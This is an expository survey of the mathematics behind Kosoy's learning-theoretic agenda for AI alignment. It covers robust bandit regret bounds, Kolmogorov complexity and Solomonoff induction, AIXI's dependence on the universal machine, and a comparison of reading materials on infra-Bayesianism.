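A class is learnable at a power rate, with regret of order T^q for some q < 1, if the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors grow slowly enough. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a rate. Between these statements there is still a gap:

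| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | Upper bound on regret, ignoring estimation error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | The theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For Kosoy's linear bandits, the general theorem improves the dependence of the regret on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. It also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary chooses each transition from a credal set. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is

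Õ(H√(S³AT))

This assumes that, for some behaviour the process allows, the agent's expected total reward from the rest of an episode never exceeds 1. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, was Õ(H²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3)), where one factor of H comes from a different reward scale. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when T is greater than S⁷A. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 6.4 billion episodes. The new bound is a theoretical improvement because it has a lower power of T, but the older result may give a better guarantee for shorter runs.

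### Which robust problems a computer can solve

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. In their 2026 paper, Kosoy and Pathak look for robust bandits with a learner that runs in polynomial time. Their arms and outcomes form balls in ordinary Euclidean space, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis requires the expected outcome y of arm x to satisfy linear equations:

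Cy + Bx + d = 0

They first describe a simple learner that works in blocks of n rounds.

1. It keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each arm, starting from a very small set.
2. If the guess allows no outcome at all for some arm, it chooses that arm. Otherwise it chooses the arm with the best worst case according to the guess.
3. It plays this arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
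4. If the average lies outside the guess, it enlarges the guess to include it.

The learner is again optimistic, assuming that the adversary has few options until it sees the adversary use more. It never has to know about options the adversary doesn't use.

The guess is an ellipsoid, and each enlargement increases its volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n enlargements. Each block that causes an enlargement adds up to about n to the regret. In the other blocks, the average reward falls short of the guaranteed value by at most about 1/√n. The total regret is therefore Õ(n + T/√n), which is Õ(T^(2/3)) for n = T^(2/3). With a million rounds, each block then has 10,000 rounds. The argument assumes that the learner can carry out step 2 exactly.

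The main theorem gives a polynomial-time policy with regret Õ(√T). This rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors because ordinary stochastic linear bandits, which already have a √T lower bound, are a special case.

The theorem excludes constraints that nearly miss the ball of outcomes. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and the expected outcome must lie on a plane at distance 0.9999 from its centre. The plane cuts the ball in a disc of radius 0.014. If the plane moves outwards by 0.0001, the disc shrinks to a point, so an error in the constraint causes an error about 140 times as large in the possible outcomes. The regret bound grows polynomially as the constraints get closer to missing the ball.

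Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of their setting are NP-hard, so under standard assumptions they have no polynomial-time learner. Linear hypotheses alone therefore do not make robust learning feasible.

Their result covers bandits, which have no state that persists between rounds. For episodic robust decision processes, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret proportional to √T. Such an algorithm would still not deal with traps, because every episode starts from the same state and a fatal mistake can ruin at most one episode.

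## Algorithmic information theory and computational complexity

Every bound so far grows with the size of the hypothesis class or the number of states, so we have to choose a class that is small enough to learn but still contains the true hypothesis. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and giving simpler ones more weight. Algorithmic information theory defines simplicity precisely. AIXI, the idealized agent that Kosoy's agenda starts from, uses Solomonoff's weights to plan.

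### Kolmogorov complexity

Choose a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min |p| over programs p with U(p) = x

A million bits of 0101… have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly produce a string that no short program prints, because there are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, enough to print fewer than one in a million of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings.

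The definition depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. By the *invariance theorem*, for any universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

To prove the theorem, let q be an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then q followed by p outputs x on U. The combined program has length |q| + K_V(x), and q doesn't depend on x, so c = |q|. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, moving from V to U increases the complexity of a million-bit file by at most 1 percent of the file's length, but for a 100-bit string the theorem gives no useful information.

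No program can compute K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program did. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program consists of the original 10,000 bits, about 20 bits for the number one million, and a few instructions. It is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. If the program for K were longer, a larger threshold would give the same contradiction.

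One can still find better and better upper bounds on K(x) by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. But a shorter program may not have finished yet, and there is no general method for determining whether it ever will.

To turn complexities into probabilities, we require that no valid program is the beginning of another. This makes programs slightly longer. From here on, K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x under this requirement. The probability that a sequence of fair coin flips starts with a given program p is 2^(−|p|), and no sequence can start with two different programs. The numbers 2^(−|p|) therefore sum to at most 1, and so do the weights 2^(−K(x)).

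### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose a universal machine reads coin flips as its program and writes output as it goes, without erasing anything. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over programs p that have just completed x when their last bit is read

M is not quite a probability measure. Some programs write x and then run forever without writing another bit, so

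M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)

A function with this property is a *semimeasure*. We can't delete the programs that get stuck, since no algorithm can identify them all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions that one can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but treats semimeasures mainly as a technical convenience.

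A Bayesian mixture gives the same prior up to a constant factor:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The sum covers every semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν.

Now let a computable source μ produce an infinite sequence of bits. Write μₜ for the true probability that bit t is 1, given the bits so far, and ξₜ for the mixture's prediction. The total expected squared error satisfies

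Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), summing over all t

For a source of complexity 100 bits, this is 0.3466 × 100, or about 35, over the whole infinite sequence. The proof has three steps.

1. The source μ is one of the terms of the mixture, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every x. Hence ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most K(μ) · ln 2, or 69.3 for a 100-bit source.
2. This logarithm is a sum with one term per bit. The expected value of each term is the *relative entropy* between the true probabilities and the prediction, which is never negative. All the relative entropies together therefore have an expected total of at most 69.3.
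3. By *Pinsker's inequality*, the squared error in predicting a bit is at most half the relative entropy. Half of 69.3 is about 35.

When K(μ) is 100, the mixture's prediction is off by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 steps on average. If the source is deterministic, a learner that always predicts the likelier bit makes at most K(μ) mistakes. At each mistake, the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of one half or less, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence at least halves. That probability can never fall below 2^(−100), so there can be at most 100 mistakes.

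The learner makes so few errors because the bound depends on the length of the truth's description rather than the number of alternatives. A class of 2^100 equally weighted hypotheses would give the same bound. Solomonoff's prior adds infinitely many more complicated hypotheses, but their total weight is limited. Those that predict badly soon lose their weight, and those that predict almost as well as the truth add little error.

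The bound is weaker for realistic sources. A hundred bits is under 13 bytes, and a source that needs a one-megabyte program has a bound of about 2.8 million. The bound also does not limit how late the errors come. If a source writes a billion 0s and then only 1s, the learner will very likely assign a high probability to another 0 just before the first 1 appears.

No computable learner can succeed on all computable sequences. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs, and the program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. Even a crude approximation by brute-force search is impractical, since testing all 2^100 programs of 100 bits at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

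### AIXI and the choice of machine

AIXI extends the mixture to environments that respond to actions:

ξ(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ)

Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is a policy that maximizes V(π, ξ), both at the start and after every history.

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, with a total error that is small in the same sense as before. But it may never learn what other actions would have done, which makes its behaviour much more sensitive to the choice of universal machine than Solomonoff's predictions are.

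Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with a *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing". Let the environment ν behave exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and give a reward of 0 forever after any other action. Then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is also a universal mixture, since it gives some weight to every environment that ξ covers. With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99 percent of the weight. Departing from π is then worth at most 0.0099, because it earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in the rest. If π is to do nothing, and doing nothing earns 0.3, AIXI does nothing. It never finds evidence against ν, because ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows π.

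Such a machine can be very close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter estimate that it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε = 0.01. Switching to it therefore raises any string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most about 7 bits, and Solomonoff's error bound by about 2.4. But the same switch can turn AIXI from an agent that explores into one that does nothing, so no invariance theorem holds for AIXI.

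They also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Its machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits, so the actions don't affect the expected reward and every policy is optimal. This machine is more contrived, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to change whenever the lifetime does.

These constructions undermine the usual senses in which AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled experts' informal definitions of intelligence into a single formula, which measures a policy by its average reward over all computable environments:

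Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

AIXI gets the highest possible score when the intelligence measure uses the same universal Turing machine as AIXI. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to 0 while some other policy scores close to 1. For some machines, a policy that always does nothing scores close to the maximum.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result for all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
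| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
| Maximal Υ | The highest average reward under the prior | Depends on the machine |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best value still available goes to zero | No policy meets it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of that gap over time goes to zero | AIXI fails, but some policies succeed |

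Pareto optimality is trivial because, for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival from the first point at which they differ. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Because AIXI discounts the future, it has to start collecting rewards early and stops exploring while it still depends heavily on its prior. An agent is *self-optimizing* if it earns as much in the long run as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter also shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent can be self-optimizing in general, since traps alone are enough to prevent it.

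The negative results don't show that AIXI would misbehave on every universal machine, but nobody has a principled way to choose one on which it wouldn't. A natural machine might avoid dogmatic priors. Markus Müller looked for one by averaging over how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he needed doesn't exist. Requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine doesn't help much, because the reference machine still has to be chosen. A machine with a dogmatic prior also takes few extra bits to describe when the policy it enforces is as simple as doing nothing.

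### What exploration recovers

AIXI mainly lacks exploration. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. In Thompson sampling, the agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then samples again.

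This agent can escape the dogmatic prior above. About one draw in a hundred gives an environment other than ν. If the best policy for that environment departs from π and the rewards continue, the agent has refuted ν. But if ν is true, the agent loses all future reward by departing from π.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't count that loss, since it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. If an agent breaks its only machine and nothing it does afterward matters, it counts as optimal from then on. Leike therefore adds the assumption that the agent can recover from mistakes, and proves that Thompson sampling then has regret that grows more slowly than time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also presents added exploration as the remedy for AIXI's failure. But for an agent that might do irreversible harm, asymptotic optimality seems to encourage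 the wrong behavior. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, another weakly asymptotically optimal agent, must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Leike also works out how uncomputable these agents are. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has. Solomonoff's prior is limit computable to any desired accuracy. AIXI is not, because it must choose an action with exactly the highest value, and more accurate estimates may never settle which of two nearly equal actions is better. A policy whose value stays within a fixed ε of AIXI's can be limit computable, though this is still far from something a computer could run.

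The thesis ends with a partial answer to the grain of truth problem, in which agents must learn about one another without ruling out the agents they actually face. Leike uses a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that may also consult it, and that randomizes its answer where a definite one would create a paradox. He uses it to construct a class of policies that contains good responses to its own members. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that many reflective oracles exist and all the agents must use the same one, so someone has to coordinate their designs in advance.

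### Simplicity in Kosoy's agenda

Kosoy keeps the idea of a prior that favours simple hypotheses, partly because such priors may give guarantees even when no hypothesis is exactly true. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a computable part of a sequence when the rest is uncomputable. For example, it learns to predict the even bits of a sequence whose even bits are all 0 and whose odd bits no program can compute. Their proof uses an unpublished theorem, which Kosoy obtained from Lattimore and judged valid. Extending the result to parts that are random, to agents that act, or to priors with limited memory is an open problem.

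An agent that acts can take a very long time to learn even a simple environment. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a 40-bit password, and has to start again after every wrong attempt. The environment is simple because describing it takes only 40 bits for the password plus a constant. It has no traps, and its diameter is at most about 80 steps. But the agent needs about 2³⁹ attempts on average, or 22 trillion keystrokes. So no regret bound can be both polynomial in complexity and diameter and sublinear in time.

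Kosoy proposes to fix this by separating an environment's structure from its random details. The *sophistication* of a string is the length of the shortest program p that outputs the string when run on some input y, where p and y together are nearly as short as possible. A random password has high complexity but low sophistication, because p can be a short program that copies y. Kosoy hopes for regret bounds that depend mildly on sophistication and strongly only on the random part, but has not proved one.

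Her most ambitious use of Kolmogorov complexity is a definition of what makes a policy intelligent. A theory of real agents has to recognize imperfect ones and infer their goals. An obvious difficulty is that any policy is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly what it does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on this basis that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals. Kosoy's *algorithmic descriptive agency measure* (ADAM) penalizes such contrived goals:

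g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where the minimum covers all policies π′ that satisfy E_{M,π′}[U] ≥ E_{M,π}[U]

Here U is a computable utility function, M is a universal machine, and the expectations use Solomonoff's prior for M. For each pair of U and M, we find the simplest policy that does at least as well as π on U. We then subtract the number of bits needed to describe U and M from that policy's complexity, and look for the pair that gives the highest result.

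For example, suppose π takes 10,000 bits to describe. If some goal and machine together take 500 bits, and no policy under 8,000 bits achieves the goal as well as π does, then g(π) is at least 7,500. If the goal is "behave like π", the goal takes about 10,000 bits to describe, so the difference is about zero. A policy that always takes the same action has low g whatever the goal, because its description is short and g(π) can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant.

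AIXI has infinite g, because no computable policy can match it for a suitable goal. Computable policies can also have arbitrarily high g. Changing the machine that defines K changes g by at most a constant, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure lacks this kind of invariance. A dogmatic machine can still make a foolish policy optimal, but having to describe that machine now lowers the score.

Much about g is unproven. Kosoy conjectures that a random process with a short description rarely produces a policy with high g. She also conjectured that if AIXI's policy is optimal for two utility functions, they must be nearly the same. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function far from anything the agent does, and Kosoy agreed that such a change refutes the second conjecture as stated.

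A more serious objection is that the best optimizers may have short descriptions. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end of the game, though this would take unimaginably long. A strong chess engine would therefore have a low g for the goal of winning, since the short program plays at least as well. Kosoy accepts the objection and regards the formula as a toy model. A realistic measure has to count computing time as well as length. In one version she adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so that searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to the total as storing n bits.

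### Bounded computation

Real agents have limited time and memory, and adding a time limit to AIXI isn't enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, for example, gives slow programs less weight. Priors like this typically lead to agents that are computable but still far too slow. Priors over small Markov decision processes allow fast planning, but they usually don't favour simple hypotheses.

Kosoy wants a prior that avoids both problems, and she calls it a *frugal universal prior*. It should give more weight to simpler hypotheses, be rich enough for sophisticated models of the world, and let an agent find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time. If there are no traps, it should also allow fast learning with a good regret bound.

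A metacognitive agent, which can run programs and observe their output, partly avoids the conflict. The hypothesis "the world behaves according to program p" is easy to state even if p is too slow to run. Even "the world is a sample from Solomonoff's prior" becomes a simple hypothesis. The agent's remaining uncertainty is about computations, and it can reduce this uncertainty by running programs.

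Complexity theory helps show which planning problems can be solved efficiently. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a proof that, when traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a handful of deterministic hypotheses. Finding a nearly optimal policy for a partially observable Markov decision process is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Simulating the same process takes only polynomial time, so a hypothesis can be easy to run but impractical to plan with.

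These are worst-case results. *Average-case complexity* is the study of whether a fast algorithm can solve a problem on all but a small fraction of inputs drawn from a given probability distribution.

For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points match. No such colouring exists if any four points are all joined to one another. Suppose a network has 10,000 points, divided into 2,500 groups of four, and a coin flip decides whether each pair of points is joined. Each group is fully joined with probability 1/64, so the chance that none is fully joined is (63/64)^2,500, or about 10⁻¹⁷. An algorithm that checks these groups, answers "no" if it finds a fully joined one and otherwise gives up is never wrong and almost always gives an answer. With another distribution, the same problem may be hard on most inputs.

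An agent's prior gives it a natural distribution over the problems it expects to face, so average-case hardness is often more relevant to it than worst-case hardness. Kosoy and Appel's 2016 paper *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, listed as bonus material on the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, applies this idea to uncertainty about mathematics. It studies the best estimates a polynomial-time algorithm can give, on average over a distribution of questions, when it can't work out the answers. As an informal example, someone without time for a full primality test might give a random 100-digit number a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, then raise this to about 1 in 61 after finding that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it.

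Cryptography also depends on average-case hardness. A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible fraction of random inputs. Recent research connects these functions to time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers assume, every fast algorithm for computing this length is wrong on at least a small fraction of random strings. An efficient agent then can't rely on finding the simplest fast explanation of arbitrary data, which is a good reason to seek priors with more structure.

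### Where a mathematician can start

Kosoy's list covers algorithmic information theory only through Hutter's and Leike's work on AIXI, and includes no textbook on it. *The Learning Problem*, an annotated reading list, recommends Li and Vitányi's *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, now in its fourth edition, as the reference for the field.

The chapter on Kolmogorov complexity in Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory* (chapter 14 in the second edition) is an easier introduction than Li and Vitányi's book, which is too long to finish before starting on AIXI. After that, the opening sections of Li and Vitányi's chapters 2 to 4 cover plain complexity, self-delimiting programs and Solomonoff's prior in full.

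Leike and Hutter's paper is a good next step because it is short, defines AIXI from scratch and proves most of its results in a few lines. Readers who find Hutter's notation difficult can also read chapters 2 to 4 of Leike's thesis, which restate the definitions with the necessary measure theory.

Readers can study Goldreich's *Computational Complexity* in parallel with Hutter, who hardly uses complexity theory. Chapter 1 briefly covers Kolmogorov complexity, and chapter 2 is enough to follow the hardness results for planning with traps. The last part of chapter 5 introduces PSPACE through games, and chapter 10 covers average-case complexity. Kosoy doesn't flag chapter 7, but its opening section on one-way functions is worth adding for readers who want to understand the cryptographic arguments.

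## Written introductions to infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism has no published textbook. Readers who know the mathematics above can choose among forum posts, a sheet of exercises and a series of introductory lessons. Most of these were written because many people gave up on the first account of the theory.

### The 2020 sequence

Diffractor (Appel) and Kosoy published the first posts on infra-Bayesianism in August 2020. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Diffractor wrote the text and filled in the proofs. They warned that the concepts build on one another and nobody could read the posts in a single sitting, and they offered a group reading on Discord. The seven main posts in LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism list have a total estimated reading time of four hours and 20 minutes, and the proofs published in August 2020 add two and a half hours.

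Readers need little mathematics beyond probability for the introduction. The second post treats hypotheses as sets in an infinite-dimensional space of measures, so readers need to know functional analysis and be comfortable with compactness. The third turns to decision theory and relies on a device called the *Nirvana trick*.

The trick handles environments that respond to what the agent would do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one, which always holds $1,000. The trick replaces the predictor with two ordinary environments, one for each prediction, and gives the agent an infinite reward if it does something other than what was predicted.

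| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy, who picks the worst environment, never allows the infinite reward, so the agent takes one box. One critic objected that the assumptions already contain this result, since one could just cross out the impossible cases. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory do roughly that and no longer need the infinite-reward trick. She cares more about learning. A classical reinforcement learner can solve the original problem by repetition but fails in other repeated games of this kind, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds in a broad class of them.

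Many readers never got that far. One gave up after four posts and, on returning, still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure (an infradistribution before normalization) was. Kosoy reportedly thought only three people in the world fully understood the sequence. In 2022, David Manheim of ALTER still recommended starting with it.

A note added to the infra-Bayesianism sequence after May 2024 warns newcomers that it uses obsolete notation and wasn't written to teach, though some of its results appear nowhere else. For example, what the sequence calls "belief functions" are now called "laws". Appel had already written that he could explain much of the material better from scratch, and that he was working on a "living textbook" to do so. LessWrong's list did not include such a textbook in May 2026.

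### Guides to the original

The first guide was adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), written for people who want help navigating the original posts. He suggests either reading it once quickly or spending between two hours and an afternoon reading it carefully. The forum's estimate of under half an hour is too low for a careful reading.

His most useful simplification is assuming finitely many outcomes. A measure on n outcomes is then a list of n numbers, and the constant for rewards in other branches adds one more number, so each element of an infradistribution is a point in n + 1 dimensions. With a single outcome, one can draw these points in a plane. The pair (0.4, 0.2) gives a reward f the value 0.4f + 0.2. The original theory also allows some negative weights, such as (−0.3, 0.5), because −0.3f + 0.5 is positive for every reward between 0 and 1.

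adamShimi also fills a gap in the third post, which doesn't say outright that the sets it works with are infradistributions when certain conditions hold. He admits that he needed about twenty Wikipedia pages to follow the functional analysis and wasn't sure he understood every proof. His guide leaves out most proofs and the later, more advanced posts. Since it follows the original's notation, it is now mainly useful to someone who needs a result from the old sequence.

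In March 2022, a post on LessWrong advertised a paid job helping to communicate infra-Bayesianism. The post has more votes on the forum's list than the introduction to the sequence. A year later, another user offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. By September 2023, the list included at least eight written attempts to explain some or all of the theory.

The longest of these introductions was probably a redistillation by the user Lorxus, a PDF of about 12,000 words "+ lots of math", published in August 2023. A reader who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory and very little topology could not follow either the PDF or the original. He asked whether he could think of the theory as keeping a convex set of distributions, discarding the impossible ones, and judging each choice by the worst of those that remain. That is almost right for a single decision, but after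 an observation it leads to the broken plans that infradistributions prevent. Someone later asked for a plain-language summary and was told that the theory's foundations had changed a good deal since the PDF.

### Learning by rebuilding the theory

Appel came to think that people would learn more by proving the results themselves. In September 2022 he released *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, modelled on an earlier set of exercises about fixed points. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, commentary and proof sketches. The sheet leads up to what Appel calls the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures, which is essentially the duality between sets and functionals.

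One exercise asks for a linear functional that cannot be written as an integral. A functional is linear if it respects sums and multiples. One reader thought of an example that can be evaluated without integrating and moved on, then suggested that the sheet make the question clearer. A functional that can be evaluated without integrating may still be expressible as an integral. For example, "take the value of f at 3" is the integral of f against the distribution that puts all its probability on 3.

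1. **Rule out finite sets.** With finitely many outcomes, let eₖ be the function that is 1 at outcome k and 0 elsewhere. Every function is a weighted sum of these, so L(f) = Σ L(eₖ) · f(k), which is an integral. An answer needs infinitely many outcomes.
2. **Find a candidate.** Take functions on the positive integers that converge as n grows, and let L(f) = lim f(n). This is linear, because the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits.
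3. **Assume it is an integral.** There would then be weights pₙ with L(f) = Σ pₙ · f(n) for every such f. The function eₖ has limit 0, so pₖ = 0, and this is true for every k. The integral is therefore 0 for every function. But the constant function 1 has limit 1, which is a contradiction.

The answer also explains why the duality theorem needs compactness. For any bounded reward f on the positive integers, let

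h(f) = lim inf f(n)

The value h(f) is the lowest value that f keeps coming close to, however far out one looks. The function h is monotone and concave, scales, and passes constants through, so it has all four properties of a lower expectation. If h came from a credal set, every distribution P in the set would satisfy E_P[f] ≥ h(f). Now let f be 0 on the first k integers and 1 afterwards. Then h(f) = 1, so P must give the first k integers probability 0. Since this holds for every k, P gives every integer probability 0, and no such distribution exists.

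Adding a point at infinity makes the theorem hold. The limit of a convergent function is then its value at the new point, so L is an integral. The space of infinite histories already contains such points, so the theorem holds there without adding any.

Working through this takes longer than reading that the space must be compact, but it shows the reader exactly which step fails without compactness. Appel wanted people to develop their own proofs, and the sheet seems well suited to that. It is a poor way to learn why anyone would want the theory, and before the release Appel himself described his exercises as short on motivation and uneven in difficulty. The published sheet stops well before learning and regret. Appel said more sheets were on the way, but the forum's list still had only Part 1 in May 2026.

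### Gelb's sequence

The authors now recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb. Its five parts were published between May and December 2025 and take an estimated 79 minutes to read, plus 24 minutes for the proofs. The first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the motivation. The second teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, so readers don't need to know it beforehand, and the third replaces single probability distributions with credal sets.

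The fourth part covers *supra-MDPs*, decision processes whose transition probabilities come from credal sets. They let an agent plan with a coarse description of its world. Suppose a robot's model records only whether its battery is Charged or Low. In Charged, working fast earns 1 but leaves the battery Low with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on its exact charge. Working carefully earns 0.8 and keeps the battery Charged. In Low, the robot can only recharge, which earns 0 and takes one step.

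To find the best plan, work backwards from the end:

- **One step left.** In Charged, working fast earns 1. In Low, the robot earns 0.
- **Two steps left.** In Charged, working fast guarantees 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.7. Working carefully guarantees 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so it is better. In Low, the robot recharges and then earns 1.
- **Three steps left.** In Charged, working fast guarantees 1 + 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.56, and working carefully guarantees 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6.

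The robot should work carefully twice and then fast. This guarantees 2.6 whatever the exact charge is, which the model never represents. Gelb covers an algorithm for such problems when the number of steps is finite, and the existence of a fixed optimal policy when the process runs forever with discounting.

The fifth part goes beyond credal sets and returns to predictors. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the large box is full before choosing, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the money. Even if the agent would do so, Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor expected it to take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. It is guaranteed only $1,000, the same as an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the money.

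A little noise changes this, because if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent will sometimes contradict the false prediction, and Murphy can no longer use it. *Pseudocausality* is, roughly, the condition that nothing depends on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. Gelb ends with a theorem about when, under this condition, the best policy for the infra-Bayesian model is also best for the original problem. Kosoy leans towards thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed without pseudocausality, because an agent that sees something impossible under its hypothesis has to drop the hypothesis to learn at all.

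All five parts that Gelb describes are available. The sequence is not marked as complete, but no sixth part had been promised or published by May 2026, so a newcomer can reasonably treat it as finished.

| Text | Assumes | Afterwards a reader can | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffractor and Kosoy, from 2020 | Measure theory, functional analysis | Follow the original proofs | Current notation |
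| adamShimi, 2021 | Basic probability, some patience with notation | Find results in the original posts | Most proofs, advanced results |
| *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, 2022 | Analysis, comfort with proofs | Prove the duality theorem | Motivation, learning |
| Lorxus's redistillation, 2023 | Topology, measure theory | Study an earlier form of the theory in one document | Later changes to the foundations |
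| *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, 2025 | Undergraduate probability and analysis | Begin the recent papers | Some results from the old sequence |

Gelb's sequence is the best starting point for most people. Someone who plans to prove new theorems should probably also do the exercises once they have read the third part, translating the notation as they go.

### Matolcsi's explainer

David Matolcsi, a pure mathematician, spent about three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy through MATS. On 28 February 2023, he published two posts about it. The technical one, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, compares the guarantees each theory gives for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. He judges the infra-Bayesian guarantees "pretty weak" but thinks infra-Bayesianism may be a step in the right direction.

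He returns to the agent that chooses a bad action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and asks whether infra-Bayesian hypotheses rule it out. Suppose the agent incurs a loss of 4 when it sees a 1, no loss when it sees a 0, and an additional loss of 1 when it takes the bad action. Suppose also that its observations don't depend on its actions.

If the agent's only hypothesis is that anything may happen, Murphy maximizes the agent's loss by always showing 1s, for a loss of 4 per step. Continuing the alternation would give a loss of only 2 + 1 = 3. The agent therefore has almost no regret under its hypothesis, so requiring low regret doesn't rule it out, just as in the classical theory.

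Better hypotheses help an infra-Bayesian agent even when they are incomplete, whereas a classical agent gets no such help from a partial description. Suppose the agent's trigger is instead a 1 at exactly the square-free steps, which are those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. About 61 percent of steps are square-free. Suppose also that the agent has a hypothesis specifying only that steps divisible by 4 or 9 always bring a 0. Under this hypothesis, Murphy could show 1s at the other two thirds of the steps, making the agent lose 2.67 per step. If he follows the square-free sequence instead, the agent chooses the bad action and loses 2.43 + 1 = 3.43 per step. A sensible agent would never lose more than 2.67, so low regret under this hypothesis rules out the mistake.

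Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say how many partial descriptions an agent needs, or whether they would fit in its memory. He also points out that the guarantee weakens when things go unexpectedly well. In the first example, the agent loses 2 per step in a world where only half the observations are 1s. It can lose another 1 per step by always taking the bad action and still do better than the 4 it prepared for. He illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. After some sunshine and a lucky coin that none of its hypotheses explain, the theory doesn't guarantee that it will stay away from the stove.

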